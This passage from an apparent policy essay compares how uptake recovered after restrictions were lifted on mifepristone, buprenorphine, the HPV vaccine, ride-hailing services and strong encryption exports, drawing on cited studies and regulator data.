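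The remaining explanations are the latecomer advantage and the loose rules. European countries that restricted mifepristone adopted it slowly, even some that introduced it long after doctors had agreed on how to use it. This is good evidence that the rules mattered, since a late start alone did not make the drug spread quickly there. In interviews and surveys, Canadian practitioners also described the early restrictions as an obstacle.

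Price complicates the comparison because Ontario began covering the full cost of mifepristone for everyone on 10 August 2017, three months before the last restrictions ended. Schummers and colleagues left most of 2017 out of their statistical model because the rules were changing so quickly, so their before-and-after comparison combines the arrival of the drug, free supply and ordinary prescribing. They attribute the change mainly to unrestricted availability, which seems right given how slowly the drug spread elsewhere, but we can't tell from the data how much the subsidy added.

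### Buprenorphine in the United States

The United States removed a similar restriction on buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, with much less effect. For about two decades a clinician needed a special federal permit, known as the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. Congress and the health department loosened the rules several times. *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, lists the main changes:

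- In 2006 Congress raised the limit on patients per prescriber from 30 to 100 after the first year.
- In 2016 nurse practitioners and physician assistants became eligible after 24 hours of training, and the highest patient limit rose to 275.
- In April 2021 the health department dropped the eight-hour training requirement for eligible clinicians who treated no more than 30 patients.

Relaxing the training requirements in 2021 did little to increase the number of patients on buprenorphine. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* tracked communities in four states until May 2022 and compared patient numbers with earlier trends. Communities in Massachusetts had 66 more patients (1.7%) than the trend predicted, while those in Kentucky, New York and Ohio saw no gain. Data from a grant programme for recruiting prescribers, cited in *At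 a Crossroads*, had suggested that dropping the training alone would not change prescribing much.

The waiver itself ended in January 2023. The Associated Press (2024) reported that 53,600 clinicians were prescribing buprenorphine by the end of that year, 27% more than a year earlier, but that the number of patients had risen by only about 2%, to around 845,000. These figures imply that the average prescriber went from about 20 patients to 16. Even if the new prescribers had brought in every additional patient, they would have averaged only one or two each. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) summarises a later national study that also found more prescribers and fewer patients for each.

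In national data, *Buprenorphine Dispensing after Elimination of the Waiver Requirement* (Chua, Bicket and colleagues, 2024) found a modest rise in the number of people starting treatment, but this number didn't keep growing, and the total number of patients did not change significantly. According to *Why Aren't Buprenorphine Prescriptions Taking Off?*, Chua concluded that ending the waiver "was insufficient to increase overall use". In Massachusetts, which has detailed prescription records, *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in the number of prescriptions or its trend.

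All these studies compare a place with its own past, because the waiver ended everywhere at once and no state could serve as a control. If the number of patients would otherwise have fallen in 2023, ending the waiver may have helped more than the figures suggest. But the number of patients was roughly flat during 2022, at 810,000 to 830,000 a month, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.

Clinicians seem to have kept buprenorphine from spreading quickly after the waiver requirement ended. Addiction can last for years, so people who went untreated under the requirement could still need the drug. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* reports that many clinicians who already had a waiver prescribed little, so something other than the requirement was holding them back. In a survey it describes, 64% of primary care clinicians without a waiver reported being more likely to prescribe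 when the conditions of their own practice were taken into account. Such intentions may not predict what clinicians do, since more than half of Western Australian growers supported GM crops just before the ban ended but few planted them.

Stigma also discouraged patients and clinicians. In mid-2023, a new federal rule required addiction training for everyone who prescribes controlled substances, according to the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*. The rule may have added a small burden, but it applied to all such drugs and gave prescribers no particular reason to avoid buprenorphine. Brendan Saloner, an addiction researcher at Johns Hopkins University who did not take part in the national study, told the Associated Press that the government should encourage and even compel hospitals to offer more treatment.

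### The HPV vaccine in Japan

For almost nine years, Japan's government did not actively recommend the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, although eligible girls could still get it. Public subsidies for the vaccine began in late 2010. In March 2013 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun published a story about a girl who had trouble walking and doing mathematics after her vaccination, and other newspapers' coverage turned hostile. The vaccine joined the routine national programme in April, but on 14 June the health ministry told local governments to stop actively encouraging it. Later investigations found no causal link between the vaccine and the symptoms, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*.

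Without the recommendation, HPV vaccination in Japan almost stopped. The number of girls who had a first dose fell from 98,656 in the fiscal year that began in April 2013 to 1,834 in fiscal 2016, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's progress report on HPV vaccination, *HPVワクチンの接種状況について（報告）* (2025). In *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) found that routine vaccination reached 72% of girls born in fiscal years 1994 to 1999 but fewer than 5% of those born from 2000 to 2003.

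The barrier had partly fallen, and vaccination had begun to recover, before the ministry resumed its recommendation in April 2022. In fiscal 2020 the ministry asked local governments to post information about the vaccine to eligible families, and first doses rose from 17,297 in fiscal 2019 to 198,474 in fiscal 2021. When the recommendation resumed, a three-year programme also began offering free vaccination to women born in fiscal 1997 to 2007 who had missed the vaccine.

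Yagi's tables for the ministry, *HPVワクチンの2025年度末までの累積接種率* (2026), give cumulative HPV vaccination rates up to March 2026 by year of birth. The table below compares them with earlier figures from Yagi and colleagues for vaccination at school age.

| Year of birth (fiscal) | First dose through the school-age programmes | First dose by March 2026, including catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 78.5% | 88.3% |
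| 2000 | 14.0% | 49.7% |
| 2002 | 0.8% | 45.7% |
| 2005 | 23.7% | 54.8% |

The catch-up programme reached a large share of the women who had missed the vaccine, but their vaccination rate remains far below that of women a few years older. Uptake also peaked at the end of the programme, whereas pent-up demand should produce a burst as soon as a barrier falls. Among women born in fiscal 2002, about 9% had their first dose in each of the first two years and 26% in the third and last. The approaching end of free doses brought in many more people than the start of the programme had, though the ministry had also started an information campaign through universities in June 2024.

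Deliveries to clinics rose from 108,000 doses in December 2023 to more than 550,000 a month between August and December 2024, but manufacturers still could not keep up with the late rush and had to ration shipments. The government then allowed women who had received at least one dose to finish the course free during the following year. Deliveries dropped to 25,000 in January 2025, jumped to 640,000 in March, when the programme closed, and fell to 33,000 in May. In the first half of fiscal 2025, deliveries were within about 130,000 doses of their level in the first half of fiscal 2021, before the recommendation resumed. That comparison makes the slump look slightly worse than it was, because younger girls now need two doses instead of three.

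Girls who became eligible after 2022 give a better idea of ordinary demand. In the first year of junior high school, the standard time for vaccination, 64.7% of girls born in fiscal 1999 had their first dose, compared with 20.4% of those born in fiscal 2011 and 17.6% of those born in fiscal 2012. The final gap is smaller because many girls now wait until they are about to lose their entitlement at 16. Of those born in fiscal 2009, 55.1% had at least one dose by March 2026.

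The vaccine has therefore spread more slowly since the barrier fell than it did when it was new, although it is now a better product. The newest version protects against the virus types that cause 80–90% of cervical cancers, up from 60–70% for the older ones. Price is unlikely to be the reason, because the vaccine was free or nearly free in both periods. The first subsidies were temporary, which may have hurried some families into using them. But the most likely explanation for most of the difference is that official doubt damaged trust in the vaccine, and the change of advice didn't fully restore it. Larson and colleagues, cited by Yagi and colleagues, found that public concern grew as the suspension went on. In terms of the waiting-list models, the long delay reduced the number of people who would want the product on their own.

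It is too early to call this a lasting loss. In 2024, Yagi and colleagues estimated that 42% of girls born in fiscal 2009 would be vaccinated if the rate at each age stayed at its 2022 level. Actual coverage is already 13 percentage points higher. Forecasts from the first year after a barrier falls can be too low, much as S-curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling. However, coverage by the end of school is still well below its pre-2013 level, and coverage at the standard age fell slightly between the two most recent groups.

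### A slump in China

China licensed HPV vaccines about a decade after the United States did, and sales were strong for years before demand fell short. The American company Merck sells its vaccine Gardasil in China through a distributor, Chongqing Zhifei, which had agreed to buy 97.9 billion yuan ($14.2 billion) of products between 2023 and 2026. Both companies evidently expected high demand to last. In 2026 they extended the arrangement to the end of 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *With Gardasil demand shortfall in China, Merck and Zhifei adjust their partnership*.

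Gardasil sales had begun to weaken in the summer of 2024. Merck stopped shipments to China from February 2025 and withdrew its target of $11 billion in annual Gardasil sales, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck halts Gardasil shipments to China, withdraws $11B sales target*. Worldwide sales in the first quarter of 2025 were $1.3 billion, 41% less than a year earlier. In *MSD's Gardasil sales slide further due to China constraints*, Philpott (2025) attributes the drop to China. Annual sales fell from $8.6 billion in 2024 to $5.2 billion in 2025.

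These figures exaggerate the fall in vaccinations, because Merck records a sale when it ships to the distributor. Suppose clinics give 100 doses a year and the distributor has 50 more in stock than it needs. If it stops restocking until the surplus is gone, Merck ships only 50 doses that year, although clinics still give 100. According to The Irish Times' *MSD shares sink 11% after vaccine shipments to China are halted* (2025), Merck said the pause would help clear excess stock and support its partner's finances. Sales must have exceeded demand earlier, while the distributor was building up that stock.

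Real demand was weak too, though the reason is less clear. People need only one course of the vaccine, so sales may have slumped because most of those who had been waiting were vaccinated and few others followed. A company that mistakes such a rush for ordinary growth will commit to buying too much. This would explain the pattern well, but Merck blamed cheaper rival vaccines, and Pink Sheet's *Merck's Gardasil Sales In China May Be Impacted By Anti-Corruption Crackdown* points to a campaign against bribery in health care, which reduced contact between the company and medical staff.

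Vaccination figures for all brands would help separate these explanations. If Chinese women had moved to cheaper vaccines, total vaccinations would have held up while Gardasil's share fell. If the eager buyers had run out, the total would have fallen too. The market was not saturated in either case, since Merck was still counting on a large number of unvaccinated women and on new sales to men, according to Caixin Global's *MSD Halts Supply of HPV Vaccine to China After Slump in Demand* (2025). Worldwide Gardasil sales recovered to almost $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than analysts had expected, according to trend.at's *Krebsmittel Keytruda treibt Merck & Co Umsatz an* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether China was responsible.

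### Why the outcomes differed

The spread of these medicines depended more on whether the people who controlled access wanted to use them and were held back by the rule than on how many patients were waiting. Mifepristone spread fastest, although it had no queue of waiting patients. Ontario's doctors and pharmacists took it up as soon as they could handle it like any other drug. Buprenorphine hardly spread, despite a large number of untreated patients. American clinicians gained the same freedom with it, but most of the new prescribers treated very few people.

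Before lifting a barrier, governments can look for signs that it is not the main constraint by checking how many people who already have permission use it. If licensed clinicians are turning patients away because they have reached their limit, lifting the limit should help. If most of them treat far fewer patients than they are allowed to, as many did with buprenorphine, the rule is probably not the main constraint. But the rule itself can cause low use, because a burdensome permit can leave its holders without colleagues to share the work or cover for them.

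Leaving part of a barrier in place matters only if that part is what holds people back. The United States approved mifepristone but limited who could dispense it, and took more than a decade to reach the share that Ontario reached in under three years. With buprenorphine, neither the partial change of 2021 nor the full repeal of 2023 had much effect. Japan kept the HPV vaccine legal and subsidised but suspended its official recommendation, which cut first doses by 98% within three years. Healthy teenagers take this vaccine on official advice, so the recommendation was the support it needed most.

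A delay that gives rivals time to establish themselves should reduce later uptake more for a vaccine than for a drug with new patients every year. A Chinese woman who has completed a course of a rival HPV vaccine has little reason to pay for another. Surgery was the alternative to mifepristone, but someone who had surgery in 2015 could still choose the drug in 2018 if they needed another abortion.

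There are too few cases, with too many features changing at once in each, to tell how much each factor contributed. Canada combined loose rules, free supply and a willing medical profession, and each might have achieved less alone. The 15-country study supports the importance of money and medical capacity but provides little evidence about trust, which seems to have been decisive in Japan.

Counting users can also overstate a recovery in medicine, because a treatment's benefit may depend on when people receive it. A household that bought its first television in 1953 could enjoy it as much as one that bought in 1949. HPV vaccines, however, work best before a person is exposed to the virus. Yagi and colleagues report that Japanese women born in fiscal 2000, the first group to lose the recommendation, already had higher rates of infection with the two most dangerous types and more abnormal cervical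 cells. About 36% of them received a first dose during the catch-up years, when they were in their twenties, which was probably too late to prevent an infection in some of them.

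## Ride-hailing after bans

Companies such as Uber and Lyft let passengers order and pay for a ride through an app, often from someone driving a private car. They need only drivers with cars, passengers with phones and permission to operate, whereas a patient needs a clinician to prescribe a medicine. Most bans targeted the drivers rather than the apps. In 2016 a Danish appeal court upheld a student's conviction for driving for Uber without a permit to drive for a living or a taxi licence for his car (Fortune, 2016).

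A banned service can therefore return in two ways. The government can relax its rules on drivers, as Texas, New York State and British Columbia did, or the company can accept the rules and work with licensed taxis, as Uber did in Hungary and Denmark.

Rides are a service, like the haircuts in Beraja and Wolf's comparison, so nobody makes up for the rides they missed during a ban. Pent-up demand for ride-hailing can only come from people who start using the app as soon as they can.

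### Austin's local replacements

Uber and Lyft left Austin after a May 2016 vote, although the city never banned ride-hailing. Voters rejected a proposal to let the companies run their own background checks on drivers, so drivers still had to give fingerprints, a rule that Fortune (2017) describes as a particular sticking point. The companies had spent $8.2 million on the campaign, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hailing a Different Ride in Austin* (2017). They returned on 29 May 2017, after a state law overrode the city's rules.

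Several smaller companies filled part of the gap, including RideAustin, a nonprofit that local business figures founded in response. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas* describes a survey of 1,840 former Uber and Lyft users. Only 40% of them moved to another ride-hailing company, while 60% walked, cycled, drove or found some other way to travel (Texas Tribune, 2017). About half of those who stayed with ride-hailing used RideAustin most often, and about a third used Fasten. University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* cautions that the results may not apply to the whole city.

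The apps that had replaced Uber and Lyft in Austin lost customers within days of the two companies' return. RideAustin completed about 59,000 rides in the week before Uber and Lyft came back, 26,000 the week after and 22,000 the week after that, according to Government Technology. Students leaving for the summer reduce demand, but that can't explain a fall of more than half in one week. RideAustin's managers had hoped to keep 20–25% of the market, according to GEO. By July 2017 it was providing about 20,000 rides a week, which its chief executive had called the minimum it needed, CultureMap Austin reports. Fare left Austin in June 2017, GetMe suspended its service in December, and Fasten announced its sale and departure the following March.

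Riders may have preferred Uber and Lyft. The local blog Austin Startups' *The Austin Ride-Hail Chronicles* concludes that the 2016 vote reflected the views of residents in general, most of whom had never used ride-hailing, rather than those of the apps' users. Price also mattered. BuzzFeed News' *Uber And Lyft Are Back In Austin* describes promotions and lower fares after the companies returned, and RideAustin estimated that its drivers' average earnings per trip fell from $14.43 to about $12.70 in the first week.

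RideAustin's losses show how quickly its riders switched back to Uber and Lyft, but not how much of the market the two companies regained. Measuring that would require the companies' trip counts and evidence on how many of the 60% who had given up ride-hailing returned. People who had accounts before May 2016 were returning customers, so the quick recovery is weak evidence about places where hardly anyone had used the service.

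### Vancouver's monthly record

Supporters quoted in Daily Hive's *Ride-hailing use in Metro Vancouver soars* said Vancouver was the last major urban region in Canada and the United States to allow services such as Uber and Lyft. The services started there in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic. Companies in British Columbia have had to report their trips to the provincial regulator since 2019, according to the Passenger Transportation Board's *Data newsletter first issue* (2025), so outsiders can check what happened.

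The table covers the Lower Mainland, the region around Vancouver, including Whistler. The figures up to 2021 come from Hara Associates' *Economic Effects of Covid-19 on the BC Passenger Transportation Industry* (2021), a study for the regulator. The 2025 figures come from the Passenger Transportation Board's *Trip volume indicator* (2025).

| Month | Ride-hailing trips | Taxi trips | Ride-hailing share of the total |
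|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | none licensed | 1.73 million | 0% |
| February 2020 | 0.42 million | 1.36 million | 24% |
| April 2020 | 0.14 million | 0.25 million | 36% |
| October 2020 | 0.89 million | 0.72 million | 55% |
| May 2021 | 1.01 million | 0.59 million | 63% |
| March 2025 | 2.80 million | 0.57 million | 83% |

Ride-hailing took almost a quarter of the market in February 2020, its first full month, and overtook taxis that August, even though the pandemic had cut its trips by 70% between March and April. This fast start suggests pent-up demand, but even if everyone who rode in February 2020 had been waiting for years, they were a small part of eventual demand, unless a lack of drivers held trips down. The region's companies carried more than 3.5 million trips in November 2025, according to Daily Hive, and the February 2020 total was only about 12% of that. Trips were still growing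 by 12% a year in March 2025, which looks more like ordinary diffusion than the release of pent-up demand.

In March 2025, ride-hailing carried 2.8 million trips, while taxis carried about 1.2 million fewer than in March 2019. Trips lost by taxis therefore account for less than half of the ride-hailing total. The rest must have come from population growth, people who would otherwise have travelled another way, or people who would have stayed at home. Hara Associates reports that total trips also rose soon after other Canadian cities licensed ride-hailing, by 26% in Calgary, 48% in Toronto and 75% in Ottawa.

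Comparing Vancouver with Seattle gives a rough test of whether a late starter catches up. Uber and Lyft provided about 91,000 rides a day in Seattle in the spring of 2018, or 2.8 million a month, according to CommonWealth Beacon. Vancouver reached that number in March 2025, nearly seven years later. Ride-hailing had started in Seattle in the early 2010s, so this gap was about as long as Vancouver's original delay, and Vancouver had made up little or none of it. The two regions differ in population, however, and Vancouver would probably have done somewhat better if the pandemic had not interrupted its growth in the first year.

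### Upstate New York

Upstate New York opened to ride-hailing on 29 June 2017, but a similar test isn't possible there. The state legislature had moved the date forward so that the companies could start before Independence Day, according to the New York State Senate. Two weeks later, the governor was asking for patience and calling the services "a welcome relief" (DeWitt, 2017).

Most public evidence on ride-hailing after bans comes from the companies. In Metro US's *A look back at Lyft's first year operating across New York state*, Lyft reports 375.5 million rides across the United States and Toronto and ranks New York among its best markets, but that ranking includes New York City, where Lyft had operated since 2014. Massachusetts, however, requires companies to report trips, and its regulator counted 65 million in 2017, according to the Massachusetts Convention Center Authority. Seattle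 obtained its numbers only after a long court fight.

DeWitt reports that Lyft agreed to pay the Buffalo area's transport authority $3 for each ride, while Uber agreed to pay a flat $180,000 for the first year. At Lyft's rate, that would cover 60,000 rides, so Uber probably expected to provide at least that many, though the actual number may have been different.

### Returning through taxi companies

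Uber had operated in Hungary for two years and had nearly 1,200 drivers when it left in July 2016 because a new law made its service unworkable, according to Fortune (2016). It returned to Budapest on 13 June 2024 in partnership with Főtaxi, the country's leading taxi company. This time it had to use licensed taxis and charge the city's fixed fares (Daily News Hungary, *Uber available in Budapest again*, 2024).

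By March 2026 Uber had 2,500 registered drivers in Budapest, about twice as many as before it left, according to XpatLoop's *Only Two Local Taxi Firms Survive in Budapest* (2026), which summarises a report by the Hungarian news site Telex. Many had come from local taxi companies, two of which no longer had enough drivers to operate sustainably.

While Uber was gone from Budapest, the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt became well established there. It grew from 900 cars in 2019 to more than 3,000 in 2026 and was still larger than Uber almost two years after Uber returned. Unlike RideAustin, Bolt operates in many countries and could afford to compete. People in Budapest could still order rides by app after the law drove Uber out, so ride-hailing was already spreading there before Uber returned.

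XpatLoop reports that the two companies together hold about 70% of the Budapest market, but this appears to be a share of cars, not trips. Together they have 4,500 to 5,000 of the city's 6,500 to 7,000 taxis. Their separate totals add up to more than 5,000, so some drivers probably work for both.

Denmark's experience was similar. Uber started there in 2014 and withdrew in April 2017, after parliament passed a law requiring fare meters and seat sensors. The Local's *Uber set for Danish return after seven years away* reports that Uber agreed to return with Drivr, a small Copenhagen taxi company that would provide the cars and drivers. The Danish competition authority's *Uber International Holding B.V.'s erhvervelse af Greenfleet Holding A/S* (Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, 2025) covers what followed, but gives market shares only as ranges.

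| Share of taxis in Greater Copenhagen | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivr, Uber's partner | 5–10% | 20–30% |
| Dantaxi, the largest company | 50–60% | 30–40% |

Drivr at least doubled its share in six months, but the authority found that Drivr was gaining taxi owners while Dantaxi was losing them. At least part of Uber's rapid growth therefore came from existing taxis changing companies, and the shares don't show whether people in Copenhagen took more rides. Uber supplied no data of its own, arguing that the available figures were too patchy to support an assessment.

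In May 2025 Uber bought Dantaxi, which gave it a network of more than 3,500 drivers in 75 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, according to Triton (2025), the seller. In August 2026 the Danish Competition Council ordered Uber to sell one of Dantaxi's two dispatch centres, along with its brand and app bookings, because it found that the purchase had removed the competition created by Uber's return (*Uber is required to divest a significant part of Dantaxi*, 2026).

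### Why growth was so fast

One reason may be that many people already had the app. In 2023, people opened Uber's app almost 100,000 times in Budapest, where it offered no rides, according to Hungary Today (2024). That is only about 270 times a day, and many of those people were probably tourists. The figure shows that Uber was already known there, but it is weak evidence that many locals were waiting to use it.

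Uber also offered discounts and driver incentives when it arrived in Budapest. Passengers could take up to three free rides by the end of June 2024, worth up to 5,000 forints each, and drivers who met certain conditions paid no commission for three months, according to We Love Budapest (2024). Trade Magazin's *Uber has too many promotions* reports that in July Uber offered 80% off up to five trips, then 50% off. Early demand at these prices can't show how many people had been waiting to use Uber at the ordinary fare.

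British Columbia offers better evidence that the companies' resources mattered. Several small companies had licences for the whole province, but the regulator restricted Uber and Lyft to the Lower Mainland. In May 2021, ride-hailing companies provided about one million trips there and fewer than 4,000 in the region around Victoria, where they had under 3% of the market. Victoria is smaller and depends more on tourism, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

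Hara Associates attributes the difference to the need to start with many cars. A company with few cars keeps customers waiting, so they go back to taxis, and its drivers travel longer to each pickup, which raises the cost per trip. Only companies with plenty of capital could overcome this during the pandemic. The comparison can't show that Victoria had no pent-up demand for ride-hailing, since people can't use a service that has no cars nearby.

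Drivers can join quickly because they usually already own a car or drive a taxi. Hungary Today reported that drivers could join Uber's platform within days. Even in British Columbia, where drivers need a commercial licence and the pandemic delayed driving tests, trips in the Lower Mainland reached a million a month within 17 months. Nearly three quarters of drivers in Metro Vancouver spend less than 25 hours a week on the apps, according to Daily Hive. The supply coefficient in the waiting-list model is therefore much higher than for Israeli telephones.

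### Japan's limited opening

In April 2024 Japan began letting people with ordinary driving licences carry paying passengers in their own cars, but it kept supply tightly limited by allowing this only on set days and at set hours, under the management of a taxi company, according to Nordot. The aim was to relieve a shortage of taxi drivers, not to open the market to new competitors.

A year later the service had reached all 47 prefectures but had only about 3,300 registered drivers, according to *Ride-Hailing Services Spreading in Japan*. By comparison, Uber alone had 2,500 drivers in Budapest. Even so, the transport ministry reported that more than 90% of people who tried to book a ride by app late at night or early in the morning in major cities now succeeded, up from about 70%. The figure doesn't count people who had stopped trying, or who would have travelled more if rides had been cheaper.

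As with partly lifted restrictions on medicines, the remaining rules left the decision to those with limited reason to expand the service, in this case taxi companies. Private drivers can help a taxi company serve more customers, but they also compete with its own taxis. By late July 2025, 143 of Tokyo's 307 taxi companies were taking part, and only 11 had joined that year, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism's *日本版ライドシェア（道路運送法第78条第3号の自家用車活用事業）の実施事業者数*.

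Ride-hailing spread much faster among Osaka companies once the rules loosened. In December 2024 the ministry announced that it would allow round-the-clock service across the prefecture during the 2025 World Exposition (The Japan Times, 2024). Only 29 Osaka companies had joined by the end of 2024, but another 76 joined between February and April 2025, bringing the total to 105 of 176. Companies could also expect millions of extra passengers from the Exposition, so the looser rules may not have been the main reason.

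## Encryption after export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but could generally export only weaker versions. In January 2000 the US government removed most of these limits.

Foreigners could still use some encryption under the export controls. After the controls ended, websites that already encrypted moved to stronger keys within about six years, but encryption took until the late 2010s to spread to more of the web.

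### What the rules allowed

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker would have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, roughly 3 followed by 26 zeros.

Before 1994, American companies needed an individual licence to export encryption software, which the government classed as a munition. That year the State Department let them export approved software to approved countries without individual licences, and companies understood that 40-bit encryption would qualify, according to the slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. In 1995 the browser company Netscape developed SSL, which let web browsers and servers encrypt what they sent each other. Web pages that use SSL or its successor, TLS, have addresses beginning with "https".

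The government then loosened the limits in stages. It eased the rules for financial institutions in 1996 and for 56-bit products generally in 1998 (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*). Insurers and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could also get stronger products from 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any strength to individuals and companies abroad, though products still had to pass a technical review (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy*, 2000). Some foreign users therefore had legal access to strong American encryption before January 2000, the natural date for the end of the controls.

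### Foreign users during the controls

Netscape made one browser for Americans and a weaker one for export. According to a mailing-list post by de Joode, whose group distributed strong browsers over the internet, export browsers already contained 128-bit encryption but used it only with sites that held a special certificate, which at the time meant banks. The website SillyDog describes a free tool, Fortify, that turned Netscape's export version into the American one. Anyone can copy software across a border, unlike the AI chips that the US government now controls.

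Some foreign websites also managed to use strong encryption. The British internet research company Netcraft found that about one in three sites run by non-US companies could use 128-bit encryption while the controls were still in force. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* took this as a sign that the controls had barely inconvenienced foreign businesses. That conclusion seems too strong, since about two thirds of those sites couldn't use it.

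Companies outside the United States also made their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey for George Washington University, found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) attributes that survey to the debate over export controls. The count doesn't show how many people used the products, or how many companies would have made them without the controls. But it does mean foreign buyers didn't have to wait for American suppliers.

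At least one foreign alternative outlasted the controls. By 2009, OpenSSL, a software library that grew out of one written in Australia, was the dominant SSL software on servers (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009, *When Private Keys are Public*). It might have become dominant even without the controls, because it was free and anyone could adapt it.

### The first curve: stronger keys

Several surveys measured how many encrypted websites still used weak keys after January 2000, but they didn't all count the same thing. An encrypted site has a cipher, which scrambles the data with a key of 40 to 256 bits, and a public key, which proves the site's identity. Public keys use different mathematics and need to be much longer for the same security. A 512-bit public key was weak by 2000, and 1,024 bits was the usual strong choice.

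Eric Murray, a security consultant in California, tested 8,081 servers in 2000. *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards* (Livingston, 2000) reported that almost a third were weak. But Murray's *Definitions* also classed servers as weak if their certificates had expired or were self-signed, which had nothing to do with export rules. About 25% used only export-level encryption, according to the summary of Murray's talk *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001). Public keys followed much the same pattern in the figures Murray later posted in *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise* (2002). *Cryptographic strength of ssl/tls servers* (Lee, Malkin and Nahum, 2007) repeated the survey on more than 19,000 servers.

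| Date | What the survey counted | Share of servers or sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Sites outside the US offering only weak ciphers (Netcraft) | over 40% |
| June 2000 | Public keys of 512 bits or less (Murray) | 25% |
| June 2001 | Public keys of 512 bits or less (Murray) | 17% |
| March 2002 | Short public keys (Netcraft) | 18% |
| 2005 to 2006 | Weak by most of Murray's criteria (Lee and colleagues) | under 5% |
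| About 2006 | Leading sites offering only weak ciphers (Netcraft) | 0.2% |

Weak encryption had nearly disappeared within about six years, but there is no sign of a rush to upgrade in the first two. Strong software was available as soon as the rules changed, and upgrading was cheap compared with buying a television or a new kind of seed. Netcraft has a good explanation for the slow start. Browsers displayed the same lock symbol whatever the strength of the encryption, so customers couldn't see the difference and had no reason to complain.

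Comparing countries gives an idea of how much the controls contributed. In the March 2002 survey, 15.1% of American sites had short keys, even though American companies had always been free to use long ones. The figure was 26.5% in Britain, 31.9% in Spain and 41.1% in France, which had its own laws against strong encryption until shortly before the survey. More than half of the British figure therefore looks like ordinary neglect. The controls may also have raised the American figure, if some American sites ran software designed for export.

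By 2002, Britain had made up roughly 40% to 70% of the delay. The controls affected SSL for about five years, from 1995 to the start of 2000. In 2002 Britain was about a year and a half behind the United States if the British share of short keys was falling at the rate in Murray's two surveys, or three years behind at the slower rate implied by comparing Murray's 2000 figure with Netcraft's 2002 figure. But like hidden use, much of the recovery happened before the controls ended, through foreign products, exemptions and tools like Fortify, so the estimate overstates what the change in the law achieved.

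### New sites, not just upgrades

The fall in weak encryption doesn't mean that most weak sites upgraded, because the number of secure websites was also growing quickly. It grew by an average of about 65% a year in the decade after 1996, and at that rate it would have grown twentyfold between 2000 and 2006. If no weak site outside the United States had upgraded and every new site had used strong encryption, the weak share would still have dropped from 40% to 2%. Growth was probably faster in the 1990s than afterwards, but even a tenfold increase would have cut the weak share to 4%.

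The end of the controls mattered for these new sites because, as Netcraft points out, companies could now build strong ciphers into their products by default. The sites' owners got strong encryption because it came with the software, and many probably never thought about it. They hadn't been waiting for it, so this was not a release of pent-up demand.

The effect of the controls is harder to isolate because the US patent on RSA, the method that nearly all secure sites used for their public keys, expired in September 2000, between Murray's two surveys. American developers could then include RSA in free software without a licence. The patent had no force abroad, so its expiry can't directly explain why foreign sites improved. But Murray's totals combine servers everywhere, so some of the fall from 25% to 17% may reflect cheaper software in the United States. Murray also mentions faster cryptographic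 hardware and wider use of TLS as changes during that year.

### Leftovers of the restriction

Most servers that added strong encryption continued to accept weak encryption. A server and a browser agree on a cipher when they connect, so a server that still accepted export ciphers could serve old export browsers. Yilek and colleagues note that more than 90% of the servers that Lee and colleagues tested in 2005 and 2006 still supported export ciphers. The security company Qualys (2011) found that all but 24 of roughly 298,600 servers could use 128-bit encryption or better, yet 63% also accepted weaker encryption.

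Keeping the old ciphers turned out to be dangerous. In March 2015, 15 years after the export rules changed, researchers disclosed FREAK, a security flaw that depended on these ciphers. At that point, 36.7% of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 26.3% of all secure servers. A second flaw, Logjam, followed two months later and also came from 1990s key lengths (Threatpost, 2016). The flaws put American as well as foreign users at risk, although the government had designed the weak ciphers for export.

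Server owners then acted much faster than they had in the previous 15 years. In a later scan, only 6.5% of servers with trusted certificates were still vulnerable to FREAK. Publicity had less effect in 2008, after a flaw in a version of OpenSSL had made some servers' keys predictable. Yilek and colleagues followed 751 affected servers, and 30% still had the bad keys almost six months later. Replacing a key usually meant getting a new certificate, which is more work than turning off an old cipher.

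### The second curve: encrypted traffic

The share of the web that used any encryption barely changed when the controls ended. In 2010 the security researcher Ivan Ristic looked at 119 million domain names and found about 720,000 certificates that matched the name of the site, equal to 0.6% of the domain names (*Internet SSL Survey 2010*). The encrypted share of traffic was higher because popular sites were more likely to have a certificate, but it was still small in 2013. The table combines several measures because no single one covers the whole period.

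| Date | What the source measured | Encrypted share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Data downloaded on one provider's network | under 10% |
| 2015 | Pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser | about 30–45% |
| June 2016 | Data downloaded on the same provider's network | about 45% |
| November 2016 | Pages loaded in Chrome on desktop computers | over 50% |
| Around 2020 | Pages loaded in Chrome | about 95–99% |
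| July 2026 | Requests made by people on Cloudflare's network | 98.6% |

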